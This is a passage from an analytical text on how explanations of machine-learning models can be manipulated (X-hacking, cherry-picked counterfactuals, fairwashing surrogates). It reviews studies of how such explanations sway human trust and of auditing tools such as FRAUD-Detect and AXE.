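$$\text{prediction}=w\,a+(1-w)\,b$$

gives the same predictions for every value of w. At w = 1 all the credit goes to a, and at w = 0 it all goes to b. At w = −1, a even appears to count against the applicant, while b makes up for it. No amount of further data can settle which version is right as long as a and b stay equal. In simulations, Sharma and colleagues moved credit between two correlated features without losing accuracy, though less freely when the features shared less information. They report that this kind of manipulation is impossible when all the features are independent.

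They also tried it on 23 public datasets. For each one, they trained a random forest with default settings and used SHAP to identify its most important feature. They then ran an AutoML program for an hour, looking for more accurate models in which that feature fell outside the top three. They found none on about a third of the datasets. On roughly another third, the feature fell outside the top three in almost all the more accurate models. In data on heart disease, some of the more accurate models reversed the apparent effect of a person's height.

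A second program searched for accuracy and a low SHAP score at the same time. Within an hour it found a suitable model for 15 of the 23 datasets, taking less than six minutes for 14 of them. In a longer experiment with the four most important features of each dataset, 92 in all, twelve hours of searching produced no suitable model for 20 features.

These numbers probably overstate what an analyst could get past a careful reviewer. Sharma and colleagues call a model "defensible" if it beats an untuned random forest, and a reviewer might ask why the analyst didn't report the most accurate model. They also computed the SHAP scores on samples of only 100 cases, so chance may account for some of the changes in rank. They present no evidence that anyone has used X-hacking in practice.

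### Measuring hackability

Some modelling software may offer more of this freedom than others. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, proposed a score for it, called explanation hackability:

$$\text{XHack}=1-\max_{f}\;\frac{\text{number of near-best models with } f \text{ in their top } k}{\text{number of near-best models}}$$

The near-best models are those within a chosen margin of the best score, and f runs over all the features. If the software finds ten near-best models, and the most widely shared feature, income, is in the top three for nine of them, the score is 0.1.

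A score of 0 can still leave room to manipulate the story, although Woźnica and colleagues say it rules out any manipulation. Suppose all ten models rank income in their top three, but only five of them rank race there. The score is 0 because of income, but the bank can still choose a model that puts race among the top three reasons or one that leaves it out. To measure that freedom, an auditor would need the share for race alone.

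The score also can't reach 1. Each model's list contains its top k of p features, so a feature appears in k/p of the lists on average, and the most common feature must appear at least that often. With 20 features and k = 3, the score can't exceed 0.85. Because this maximum depends on the number of features, scores are hard to compare across datasets.

Comparing two programs on the same data avoids that problem. Woźnica and colleagues ran two AutoML packages, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. At small margins, AutoGluon's score was close to zero for most datasets, while H2O's scores were much higher and more varied. Both packages' scores rose as the margin widened, but the difference persisted. H2O's near-best models also gave conflicting predictions for individual cases more often. AutoGluon had the larger Rashomon sets, so a larger set doesn't necessarily leave more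 room for choosing a story.

The researchers attribute the difference to how the two packages build models, and conclude that H2O's users face a considerably higher risk of X-hacking. Part of the difference may come from how they scored features. For AutoGluon and most H2O models, they shuffled each feature's values and recorded the loss of accuracy, but for H2O's neural networks they used the networks' internal weights. Bordt and colleagues showed that two scoring methods can give different results for the same model, so mixing them could make H2O's models look less consistent than they are. Neural networks made up 12.4% of H2O's near-best models at the smallest margin and 29.9% at a wider one. Memory errors also forced the researchers to limit H2O to 20 models per run.

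### Picking one counterfactual

Counterfactual explanations leave the explainer a choice even when the model and the method are fixed. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* gives an example that shows how little the choice may reveal. A 30-year-old woman in a temporary job earns 25,000, and a lender refuses her a loan. Either of these changes would have reversed the decision:

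- She is a man and earns 28,000.
- She earns 26,000, has a permanent job and is 31.

The lender's rule is to report the explanation with the fewest changes. The upper explanation has two changes and the lower one has three, so the lender should report the upper one, which mentions gender. Reporting the lower one would be cherry-picking. In the paper's definition, the explainer has a set of models, a set of explanation methods and a rule that ranks the resulting explanations, and any explanation that isn't ranked first is cherry-picked.

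But the lender can change the rule afterwards. If it scales every feature to between 0 and 1 and measures the distance from the applicant's real data, the explanation about gender is 1.044 away and the other is 1.025 away. The lender can then say that it always reports the closest counterfactual, which is a respectable rule. The researchers call this "omittance" because the lender omits the rule it really used.

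The definition has a gap. A lender whose real rule ranks every explanation that mentions gender last would always report its top-ranked explanation, so it would never meet the definition of cherry-picking. The researchers assume that the rule is sound and fixed in advance, and they leave each field to decide which rules are sound.

A test of detection used a hypothetical provider that explains a model trained on Adult Income and avoids every counterfactual that changes sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor receives the code, the random seeds and the provider's stated rule. When the provider claimed to report the closest counterfactual, the auditor could see that it often hadn't. When it claimed to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes, the auditor found no discrepancies in the first ten cases and eight in the first hundred.

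The researchers take this as a sign that detection is hard, but detection also depends on sample size. If 8% of cases reveal the deception, an auditor who checks ten at random will miss it 43% of the time, while checking 36 gives her a 95% chance of finding at least one. Checking cases works only if the provider's stated rule and its real one give different results in at least one case, and a provider that picks its stated rule after seeing the results can try to avoid that.

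The auditor's job is much harder if she doesn't know the random seeds, because she can't rerun the procedure exactly and has to compare averages. The researchers made 100 such comparisons between explanations that could mention any feature and explanations that had to leave out the sensitive ones. In 25 of them, the restricted explanations needed fewer changes on average, so they looked better than the unrestricted ones by the stated rule. This can happen because DiCE, in the mode they used, stops at the first answer that works, and blocking some features can lead it to one with fewer changes.

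An auditor who sees only the explanations can't detect cherry-picking unless she knows something about the model or the method. For instance, if the lender says its model is linear, it can't truthfully tell women that earning more would have helped and men that earning less would have, because no linear model produces both effects.

### Honest uses of the same freedom

A flattering surrogate could also replace the model it explains. If the bank finds a rule list that makes nearly the same decisions with half the gap, it can check whether the people the list would approve repay their loans, and then use the list to decide who gets a loan. The Rashomon set would then have helped the bank treat people more equally, and the list would accurately describe the bank's decisions. Woźnica and colleagues mention research that uses these sets to find models that meet ethical constraints, or to estimate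 how uncertain a prediction is.

An explainer can also report the whole range and let the audience see what the good models agree on. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, argues that no single simplified explanation stays valid under every change in the data, and proposes building a set of explanations instead. Li uses "fidelity" to mean closeness to the true relationships in the data, not agreement with a black box. The method then merges the set into one final explanation, which no longer shows how much the explanations in the set differ.

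Li's example shows why that information is worth keeping. A formula generates 10,000 invented credit scores from four independent features, so the correct importance of each feature is known. Five types of model learn to predict the scores with low error, and SHAP measures each feature's importance in each model.

| Feature | Correct importance | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Credit inquiries | 37.5 | 35.6–41.8 |
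| Length of credit history | 31.25 | 27.7–35.4 |
| Share of credit in use | 25 | 22.6–24.0 |
| Late payments | 24 | 22.1–25.4 |

Li uses the example to show that accurate models give different explanations. The five models disagree about the order of the last two features, but all of them rank inquiries first and credit history second. An explainer who wanted to deny that inquiries matter most would have found no support in any of them, as we would expect from Sharma and colleagues' result about independent features. Someone who reported the ranges could honestly say that the top two places are clear but the order of the last two is uncertain.

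The explainer has little room in other cases too, including the third of Sharma and colleagues' datasets where an hour of searching failed. But a failed search is weaker evidence than a proof, because a longer search might have succeeded. Even an honestly reported range covers only the models that somebody tried. In Li's example, the correct importance of the share of credit in use is 25, and none of the five models reached it.

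## Do people trust a black box more after seeing a rationalizing surrogate?

A flattering surrogate is useful to the bank only if people believe it. In 2020, Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether people do, using law students and a model for bail decisions. Students who read a misleading explanation of the model were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model as students who read its actual rules. That ratio comes from only about twenty people, and the study had no group that judged the model without reading either its rules or an explanation of them.

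### Asking the audience what it wants to see

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant may go free until trial. Lakkaraju and Bastani used the records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail by state courts. Each record has 37 features, such as age, race, housing and criminal history, and shows whether the defendant later fled or committed a new crime.

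The participants were 47 law students, of whom 16 claimed in-depth knowledge of bail decisions and 31 claimed some familiarity. The paper calls them domain experts, which overstates the expertise of people still in law school.

Before building anything, the researchers showed the students all 37 features and asked which ones a model should use and which it should leave out. Race and gender received the most votes for exclusion, while previous time in jail and a previous failure to appear in court received the most for inclusion. Each pair was well ahead of the other features, so the researchers made race and gender the prohibited features and the two criminal history features the desired ones.

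This model of an audience is crude, since it represents a reader only by a few features that reassure her and a few that alarm her. But an explainer can build it with a short questionnaire, and it predicted the students' reactions well.

### A black box that people could read

The researchers built the "black box" as a readable set of nested rules so that some students could judge the model by its real workings. It used race and gender and ignored both desired features. One rule, for example, classed African American men who paid no rent as risky. The model correctly classified 83% of the defendants in the test data. It was a black box only in that the program that wrote the explanations used only its predictions, and students who read an explanation never saw the model's own rules.

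The program searched for short rule sets that matched those predictions. To produce a misleading explanation, it discarded every condition that mentioned race or gender and scored rule sets higher if they included the desired features. One resulting rule classed people charged with a felony as risky if they had an earlier arrest and had missed a court date.

In the main test, 41 of the students each saw either the black box or one of three explanations, assigned at random. They answered yes or no when asked if they trusted the underlying model enough to deploy it, then gave their reasons.

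| What the students read | Race and gender appear | Jail and missed court dates appear | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The black box itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Misleading explanation | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The three explanations have nearly the same fidelity, so fidelity can't account for the jump in trust from 10% to 70%. Trust was low whenever the explanation included race and gender and high whenever it left them out, and the students' written reasons fit that pattern. Adding the desired features didn't raise trust in a model that visibly used race.

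### How much can 41 students show?

The paper doesn't give the group sizes. The percentages suggest that 1 of 11 students trusted the black box, and 8 of 9 trusted it after reading the misleading explanation, which gives the ratio of 9.8. If those counts are right, chance would produce such a large difference only about once in a thousand experiments. The effect of hiding race and gender is therefore hard to dismiss, but its size is very uncertain. If one more student in the group of 11 had trusted the black box, the ratio would have been 4.9.

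The difference between 70% and 88% amounts to one or two students, so nobody can tell from this study whether the desired features increased trust once race and gender were removed.

Students trusted the model more after reading a misleading explanation than after reading a truthful one. That is the relevant comparison for a bank deciding whether to publish its real model or a flattering surrogate. But the study also did not test how much people trust the model without any explanation, so it doesn't show whether a surrogate would raise trust for a bank that would otherwise publish nothing.

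The study also covered only one model and one kind of decision. The students had just voted on which features a bail model should avoid, which may have taught them what to look for. They also faced no consequences for answering "yes, deploy it" in an online study, whereas a court that had to defend the model might ask for more evidence.

### Would a warning help?

The students were warned that the explanations showed only correlations, but the warning didn't mention race or suggest that anything might be missing. In a follow-up, the six remaining students explored the model with an interactive tool that could show them how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. That is encouraging, but six people is a very small sample, and the tool gave them better information, so the result doesn't show whether a better warning alone would have been enough.

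Goyal, Baumler and colleagues tested more specific warnings in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023). They asked 350 people to judge loan applicants with the help of a model biased against women. One version of the model used gender directly, and another used the applicant's university, with women's colleges acting as a proxy for gender. Some participants also saw a chart showing how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

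The charts helped people notice the bias when the model used gender as a feature, but not when it used universities. In both versions, people who saw the charts approved fewer women than people who didn't, even though those who saw gender in the chart were more likely to call the model unfair.

Halfway through, the researchers told all participants that the model approved women at about 65% of the rate for men. They told some participants which universities were mostly attended by women, and gave others only a general remark about proxies. Among people given the university model without charts, the general remark had no clear effect on how fair they thought the model was. Learning the link between universities and gender changed their opinion of the model's fairness, but not the fairness of their own decisions. People who had both the charts and a disclosure recognized the hidden bias more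 often and approved more women.

A warning therefore seems to work best when it names the fault and people can see where that fault affects the decision, but a bank that wants to hide the fault won't write such a warning.

### True details can mislead too

More recent work shows that an explainer can gain trust without stating anything false. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the American bar exam and everyone else will pass. They divided 83 people into three groups, who saw the same predictions for eight candidates with different amounts of accompanying information:

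- The baseline group saw each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note about who had developed the model.
- Another group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy.
- The remaining group saw all of this, plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates.

All the information was accurate, but none of it showed that the model used only race and gender. The accuracy figure of 93.7% could mislead, because predicting a pass for everybody would have been right 94.8% of the time.

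People who saw everything agreed with the model on 82.6% of candidates, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3%. They also reported more trust than the baseline group. In the baseline group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the groups with more information. Nobody worked out the model's full rule.

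The fairness ratings were less clear. The extra information made people rate the model as fairer across race, but the differences in ratings of gender fairness, overall bias and ethics were small enough to be due to chance.

This experiment partly fills the gap left by the bail study because its baseline group had almost no explanation. Trust rose above that baseline when people received more material. But the material wasn't a surrogate, so the experiment shows the effect of an impressive display rather than a false set of rules.

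### When a language model writes the explanation

An explainer can also use a language model to turn feature scores into readable prose. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) showed 128 people charts made with SHAP, LIME and similar tools, with and without text written by a language model. On five-point scales, the text raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 and their trust by 0.26. People with the least experience of such charts gained the most. The researchers measured only how well people felt they understood, so we can't tell whether the extra trust was deserved.

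Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether text of this kind helps with tasks. The texts described SHAP scores for forecasts of a household's electricity use, and the judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, standing in for human readers. In one task, the judges had to estimate how far off each forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time with the scores and performance figures alone, and 39.2% with the text added. The text didn't improve accuracy on any of the five tasks. It did raise the judges' confidence, and a comparison with empty text suggested that the mere presence of text was responsible. These results give some reason to suspect the same effect in people, but not much more than that until someone repeats the tasks with human judges.

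In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave participants difficult maths and science problems with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong, and paid a bonus for judging the answers correctly. Each condition had 25 participants. The table covers three of the five conditions, and its last column is calculated from the paper's other figures.

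| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Arguments that it was right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, but their figures support a weaker claim. Acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones. For wrong answers it rose from 53% to 58%, which could easily be chance because each condition included only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. The advantage of hearing both sides is larger but still uncertain.

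Fan, Zhang and Yuan (*When AI Persuades*, 2026) studied 205 people and found that those who relied on the explanation trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations almost as much as right answers. People who relied on their own knowledge trusted the wrong answers much less. Part of this difference may come from how people were grouped, since anyone who spotted an error would probably credit her own knowledge and so be counted in the second group. Still, a refused loan applicant usually has to rely on the explanation, because she doesn't know how the bank's model works.

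### Why satisfaction is a poor test

Researchers often evaluate explanations by asking people how satisfied they are. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people working on puzzles received either useful explanations or "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but contain no useful information. The useful ones led to higher scores, but the survey found no significant difference in satisfaction. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) tested for equivalence and found that both kinds satisfied people about equally.

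An uninformative or false explanation can satisfy people partly because of their prior beliefs. Miller describes a theory on which people more readily accept an explanation that fits what they already believe, and prefer one that cites fewer causes. The bank's five lines about income, debt and missed payments fit common beliefs about lending and cite few causes, regardless of how the black box makes its decisions.

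Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that favour an existing belief. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) illustrates it with an employer who believes that a PhD leads to good work. A model recommends two candidates, with explanations that attribute one recommendation to a PhD and the other to an online course certificate. The employer feels more confident about the candidate with the PhD because that explanation matches her belief, although it gives her no new evidence about whether PhDs matter.

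Lakkaraju and Bastani present their bail study as an exploration of confirmation bias, and the desired features do match what the students already believed. But the students' trust can be explained without bias. They read a set of rules that had 98% fidelity and didn't mention race, and concluded that the model didn't use race. That is a natural mistake for anyone who hasn't been shown that two models can agree for different reasons. Extra trust when the desired features appeared would be better evidence of confirmation bias, but the study found a difference of only one or two students on that comparison.

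In *HIVE* (2021), people who saw explanations of an image classifier's predictions tended to believe the predictions even when they were wrong. *HIVE* calls this confirmation bias, which is a looser use of the term because people were favouring the model's answer and not necessarily a belief of their own.

Whatever the cause, optimising for satisfaction is dangerous. If the bank tested fifty rule lists on customers and kept the one they liked best, it could end up with a rationalizing surrogate without intending to.

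### Testing what people can do

An obvious response is to give people a task that requires understanding. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify a wiggly curve. The answer depended on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. Other peaks and valleys looked similar, so people needed a highlight to show them where to look. The researchers moved the highlight to make it less accurate. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants made 20 predictions without it.

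| Share of the highlight in the right place | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so people who saw the two least accurate highlights had learned almost nothing. The drop from 100% to 85% could be chance. People's ratings of how well the explanations informed them were related to their performance only when the highlights were fully correct, so a survey would have missed the failure that the task detected.

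People must not be able to solve such a task from their own opinions. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) recommends including poor models whose predictions differ from what people expect. Otherwise a participant can give the answer she thinks is right, match a good model most of the time, and appear to have understood it.

Prediction tasks have their own weakness when the explanation is a rationalizing surrogate, because they reward fidelity. Someone who memorised the postcode list would get full marks on the town's real applicants. Baer and colleagues saw a mild version of this in some participants, who predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using. For the postcode list, it would be better to ask what happens to a woman from group B who moves north.

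Researchers can avoid the problem with an error-detection task, in which they plant a fault in the model and count how many people find it. Correll and colleagues did this when they looked for comments about race and gender. In the bail study, which can be read the same way, most people who read the misleading explanation missed the fault. Reading more carefully wouldn't have helped them much, because the rules they saw didn't mention race or gender.

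## Can an auditor tell a rationalizing surrogate from an honest one?

An auditor who has the black box's decisions can measure how much of a parity gap a surrogate hides. Proving that somebody hid it on purpose is much harder, because honest surrogates often hide part of the gap too. For example, if an analyst at the bank fits a short rule list without looking at the two groups, and the list happens to make mistakes at the same rates in both, it will still make the bank look fairer than it is.

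### How an honest surrogate shrinks the gap

In 2022, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable*, worked out why. They treat the black box's decisions as the right answers and count two things in each group. The true-positive rate t is the share of the people the black box approved whom the surrogate approves too. The false-positive rate f is the share of the people the black box refused whom the surrogate approves by mistake. If the black box approves a share p of a group, the surrogate approves

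$$t\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

When t and f are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's leaves

$$\text{gap}(c)=(t-f)\times\text{gap}(b)$$

This is why the clumsy surrogate in the loan example showed a gap of 0.17 instead of 0.20. Only a perfect copy has t − f = 1. Any other surrogate with equal error rates across the two groups narrows the gap, because the favoured group has more approvals that errors can turn into refusals, and the other group has more refusals that errors can turn into approvals.

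A cruder surrogate shrinks the gap further. With t = 0.70 and f = 0.20 in both groups, the gap would be only 0.10 and fidelity would be 75.4%, close to that of the LaundryML list for the Florida offenders.

### Is fairwashing unavoidable?

Shamsabadi and colleagues make the stronger claim, in a theorem, that whenever the black box has a gap, nobody can completely eliminate fairwashing. They exempt perfect copies as a trivial case, but some imperfect surrogates are also exceptions to the theorem.

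Their proof starts from a formula that allows the error rates to differ between groups A and B. With the terms rearranged, it reads

$$\text{gap}(c)=(t_B-f_B)\,\text{gap}(b)+(t_A-t_B)\,p_A+(f_A-f_B)(1-p_A)$$

where p_A is the black box's approval rate in group A. The proof sketch sets the last two terms to zero, notes that the remaining term is smaller than the black box's gap, and calls the shortfall irreducible. But those two terms don't have to be zero, and they can make up the shortfall.

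The bank's five-line list does exactly that. In group A it approves three of the four people the black box approved, and in group B one of the two. It approves nobody whom the black box refused. So t is 0.75 in group A and 0.5 in group B, and f is zero in both:

$$\text{gap}(c)=0.5\times0.4+0.25\times0.8=0.4$$

That is the black box's whole gap.

The theorem also assumes that the surrogate never shows a bigger gap than the black box, since no owner would want to publish one that did. That is reasonable for a bank trying to look good. It doesn't hold for an analyst who ignores the gap, and the small decision tree for the same ten applicants exaggerates the gap to 0.6. Even under this assumption, a surrogate can show the black box's full gap, as the five-line list does.

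The full proof has the same flaw. It shows that the shrinkage factor is below 1 for every imperfect surrogate, but it doesn't rule out that the other terms compensate. The narrower result that still holds is that an imperfect surrogate with equal error rates in both groups always misstates the gap, normally by making it look smaller. The researchers' experiments suggest that this is common in practice, since their honest surrogates were usually, though not always, fairer than the black boxes they explained.

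An imperfect surrogate, such as a short rule list, can show the full gap between the groups only if its error rates differ between them. An auditor therefore can't require both equal error rates and an accurate gap.

### FRAUD-Detect

The same formula led Shamsabadi and colleagues to a test for deliberate fairwashing, called FRAUD-Detect. Aïvodji and colleagues had expected detection to be difficult in practice, because flattering surrogates keep their fidelity on new people. FRAUD-Detect looks at how the mistakes differ between the groups instead. It works on the people who complained, so the auditor needs no access to the black box beyond the decisions they received:

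1. Collect each person's data, group and decision.
2. Run the surrogate on the same people.
3. In each group, compute t, f, and their complements 1 − t and 1 − f.
4. Measure how far apart the two groups' sets of rates are.
5. Report fairwashing if the distance is above a threshold.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution departs from another. If the four rates are a₁ to a₄ in the majority and b₁ to b₄ in the minority, it is

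$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} a_i\,\ln\frac{a_i}{b_i}$$

and any term with aᵢ = 0 counts as zero.

In the loan example, the flattering surrogate matches every black-box decision about the majority, so t is 1 and f is 0 for that group. For the minority, t is also 1, but the surrogate approves 400 of the 1,400 people the black box refused, so f is 0.286 and 1 − f is 0.714. The only nonzero term in the sum is ln(1/0.714), so the divergence is about 0.34. The clumsy surrogate has the same rates in both groups, so its divergence is 0.

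The table adds the crude surrogate described above and a version of the clumsy one that catches 96% of the majority's approvals instead of 90%. The black box's gap is 0.20 throughout.

| Surrogate | t and f, majority | t and f, minority | Fidelity | Gap shown | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 1.00, 0 | 1.00, 0.286 | 96% | 0 | 0.34 |
| Clumsy | 0.90, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.05 | 92.7% | 0.17 | 0 |
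| Crude | 0.70, 0.20 | 0.70, 0.20 | 75.4% | 0.10 | 0 |
| Clumsy, adjusted | 0.96, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.05 | 95.1% | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The detector separates the flattering surrogate from the rest by a wide margin. But it gives a perfect score to the crude list, which shows only half the gap, and a slightly worse score to the only surrogate that shows the gap correctly. A bank that knew this could deliberately publish the crude list to understate the gap.

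The scores can be more misleading when there are few people. The five-line list scores 0.13 on the ten applicants, although it reports their gap exactly. The divergence also has no sign, so a surrogate that exaggerates a gap can score as high as one that conceals it.

The order of the groups matters because the divergence is not symmetric. The flattering surrogate's score is infinite when measured from the minority to the majority, because the formula then divides 0.286 by the majority's rate of zero. Some of the researchers' own runs gave infinite scores because a rate in the minority was zero. An auditor would have to fix the direction and a way of handling zeros before looking at any results, or she could choose the ones that gave the result she wanted.

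Despite these problems, the four rates reveal differences that a comparison of fidelity scores would miss. The surrogate that hid the whole gap has a fidelity of 90% in each group, but the detector picks it up at once because it refuses 20% of the majority applicants whom the black box approved and none of the minority ones.

### Tests on real data

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the detector on COMPAS, Adult Income and Bank Marketing (called Marketing above). They trained four kinds of black box on each dataset: a neural network, a random forest, and two methods that build many small models in sequence, AdaBoost and gradient-boosted trees. They used logistic regressions and decision trees as surrogates. They then lowered the maximum gap allowed for the surrogate and measured how the divergence changed.

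The divergence rose as the visible gap fell. For a decision tree explaining a random forest on COMPAS, halving the visible gap quadrupled the divergence. The reported averages for the same pair show a smaller increase, from 0.15 for "5% fairwashing" to 0.23 for 50%, and the scores for 50% varied by about 0.1 between random splits of the data.

On Marketing the divergence barely moved, averaging 0.03 to 0.05 for 5% fairwashing and 0.03 to 0.06 for 50%. Fairwashing also reduces fidelity least on Marketing, so the detector works worst on the dataset where fairwashing is easiest. Both results are probably due to the small unfairness gap. A surrogate can hide half of a small gap by changing very few decisions, which hardly affects the error rates.

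An auditor therefore can't use the same threshold for every dataset. With a threshold of 0.1, the auditor would flag the average surrogate on COMPAS even at 5% fairwashing, but pass the average surrogate on Marketing at 50%. The researchers advise setting the threshold just above the irreducible shortfall. But that shortfall is a difference between approval rates, while the threshold applies to a divergence, and a larger shortfall doesn't always mean a larger divergence. The clumsy and crude surrogates, for example, fall short by 0.03 and 0.10, yet both have a divergence of zero.

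The auditor could calibrate the threshold by fitting honest surrogates to the same decisions and scoring them. She would then have less need of the bank's surrogate, because she would have honest ones of her own.

### An explainer who knows about the test

A dishonest bank could read the paper and add the detector to its search. Shamsabadi and colleagues simulated this by extending Fairness in the Rashomon Set, which finds the smallest gap at a given fidelity. Their version looks for the smallest gap among high-fidelity surrogates whose divergence stays below the auditor's threshold. They tried six thresholds between 0.01 and 0.2.

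On COMPAS, an AdaBoost model had a parity gap of 0.214. With the threshold at 0.2, the adversary found a surrogate that passed the test and showed no gap. A stricter threshold of 0.1 left less room for concealment, and the smallest gap the adversary could show was 0.107.

At a threshold of 0.1, the adversary could no longer erase the gap, but it still hid half of it. The researchers present this result as evidence that the detector is robust. Stricter thresholds narrowed the range further, but 0.1 is already at or below the average score of a COMPAS surrogate with only 5% fairwashing. A threshold strict enough to stop a clever bank will therefore also flag many banks that are nearly honest.

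In the loan example, suppose the bank copies every decision about the majority and approves refused minority applicants until it reaches the threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, it can approve 133 of them, which hides a third of the gap. At 0.2, it can approve 253, which hides almost two thirds. The bank may be able to hide more if it also changes decisions about the majority.

The simulated adversary could also have been stronger. On Adult Income, its search did not find the smallest gap the constraints allowed, so a better search might get more past the detector there.

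### Honest surrogates with uneven errors

FRAUD-Detect assumes that an honest surrogate approximates the black box about equally well in both groups. Balagopalan and colleagues found that ordinary surrogates often don't, and the difference can be well above their headline figure of 7%. For unmanipulated LIME explanations of a neural network on Adult Income, the share of decisions that matched the network's differed by 20.6 percentage points between women and men.

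Fidelity can differ between groups even when the black box itself shows little disparity. In one example, a black box that predicted deaths in intensive care had a parity gap of about 1% between women and men. A small decision tree fitted to it still ranked patients less faithfully for one sex than for the other, with a difference of 8.1 points on a score that measures ranking. Using fewer features tended to make such differences worse, which is a problem for surrogates short enough for people to read.

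Most of this unevenness did not distort the parity gap by much, because wrongful approvals and refusals cancel in the average signed error, which was similar in both groups. In the case with the 20.6-point difference in fidelity, the signed errors differed by only 0.8 points, though the two figures may not be strictly comparable because the paper mentions a cutoff for the matching decisions but not for the signed errors. The largest difference in signed errors was 4.9 points, for a decision tree that explained predictions of who would pass the bar exam. A detector that reacts to any difference in error rates may therefore flag surrogates whose parity gap is almost correct.

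In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024), Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues looked for the causes of these disparities. They generated artificial data so they could change one thing at a time, trained black boxes on it, and explained them with LIME. In one experiment, they deleted from the training data everyone in the disadvantaged group whose value on an important feature fell below a cutoff, but kept such people in the test data. A bank's records would have a similar gap if it had never lent to poorer minority applicants. In another experiment, the same feature affected the outcome differently in the two groups. In a third, they withheld a feature that affected the outcome directly.

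Each of these changes made LIME's fidelity more unequal, and the effect was stronger for neural networks than for linear models. The same pattern appeared on Adult Income for features that work differently in the two groups and for missing features. These faults are common in real data, so an auditor who finds uneven errors has to rule them out before she blames the bank. Even if they are the cause, the bank still has to tell people about the unevenness.

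Explanations can also be unequal in ways that error rates don't measure. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) studies explanations of language models using pairs of sentences that differ only in words such as "she" and "he". Besides faithfulness, it considers whether explanations for one gender are more complicated or change more when the sentence changes slightly. A surrogate could pass FRAUD-Detect and still be harder for one group to use.

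### Why not just compare the gaps?

To run FRAUD-Detect, the auditor needs each person's group, the decision they received, and the surrogate's output for them. With the same data, she can compute the black box's gap and the surrogate's gap, then subtract to find how much the surrogate hides. In the loan example, the gaps would be 0.20 and 0, so she would find a hidden gap of 0.20 without computing a divergence or choosing a threshold.

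Shamsabadi and colleagues reply that such a difference can't establish fairwashing, because innocent design choices also change the gap. That is correct, but uneven error rates can also have innocent causes, so the regulator can't tell from either calculation what the bank intended. If she mainly wants to know how the bank treats the two groups, the black box's gap of 0.20 is the figure she needs, and she should compute it before she looks at the surrogate.

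The error rates can help the auditor find out why the gaps differ. If t and f are similar in both groups, the surrogate is probably just too crude, and a longer rule list might fix it. If nearly all the mistakes are cases where the surrogate approves minority applicants whom the black box refused, she has a specific pattern to ask the bank about. She learns more from the eight rates than from the single number FRAUD-Detect computes from them.

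They also help when only refused people complain, in which case the black box's gap among the complainants is zero. The false-positive rates can still be calculated, and the flattering surrogate would approve 28.6% of the refused minority applicants and nobody from the majority. Those 400 people could notice the problem themselves, because they were refused despite qualifying under the bank's stated rules. The bank could avoid this by having the surrogate refuse majority applicants instead, since people who got their loans have no reason to complain. The surrogate would then disagree with the black box on 1,600 decisions, and its fidelity would fall from 96% to 84%.

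The detector covers only the parity gap. The researchers chose this measure because an auditor usually doesn't know the true outcomes. They point out that it is paradoxical to treat an unfair model's decisions as the truth, as the 2021 study of fairwashing did for three of its measures. They leave measures based on true outcomes for later work.

### Scoring the reasons

An auditor cannot expose a false reason by comparing outputs if that reason produces the right decisions. For the postcode list, FRAUD-Detect returns zero, and the direct comparison of gaps also finds nothing.

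*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* tests a score called AXE that looks at which features an explanation names. It applies to methods such as LIME and SHAP and works as follows:

1. Take the n features that the explanation ranks highest for one person.
2. Find the k people in the data who are most like her on those features alone.
3. Predict her decision from the black box's decisions about those k people.
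4. Repeat for everybody, using each person's own explanation, and count how often the prediction is right.

AXE gives an explanation a high score if the features it names are enough to recover the black box's decisions. It uses only real people from the data, so it is protected against the attack by Slack and colleagues, which exploits invented cases.

The researchers repeated that attack on data about German credit, COMPAS and crime in American communities. Each black box based its decisions on race or gender alone, and the attack was meant to make LIME or SHAP attribute them to one or two harmless features, called foils. AXE scored the correct explanation higher in all ten combinations of dataset and attack. Explanations that identified race or gender scored between 0.96 and 1.00, and those that identified a foil scored between 0.68 and 0.77.

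Two older scores did worse. One changes the features that an explanation calls important and measures how much the model's output moves. It ranked the explanations wrongly in three of the ten cases. The other does the same with the features called unimportant, and it ranked them wrongly in seven. Both scores depend on invented inputs, so the rigging distorted them too.

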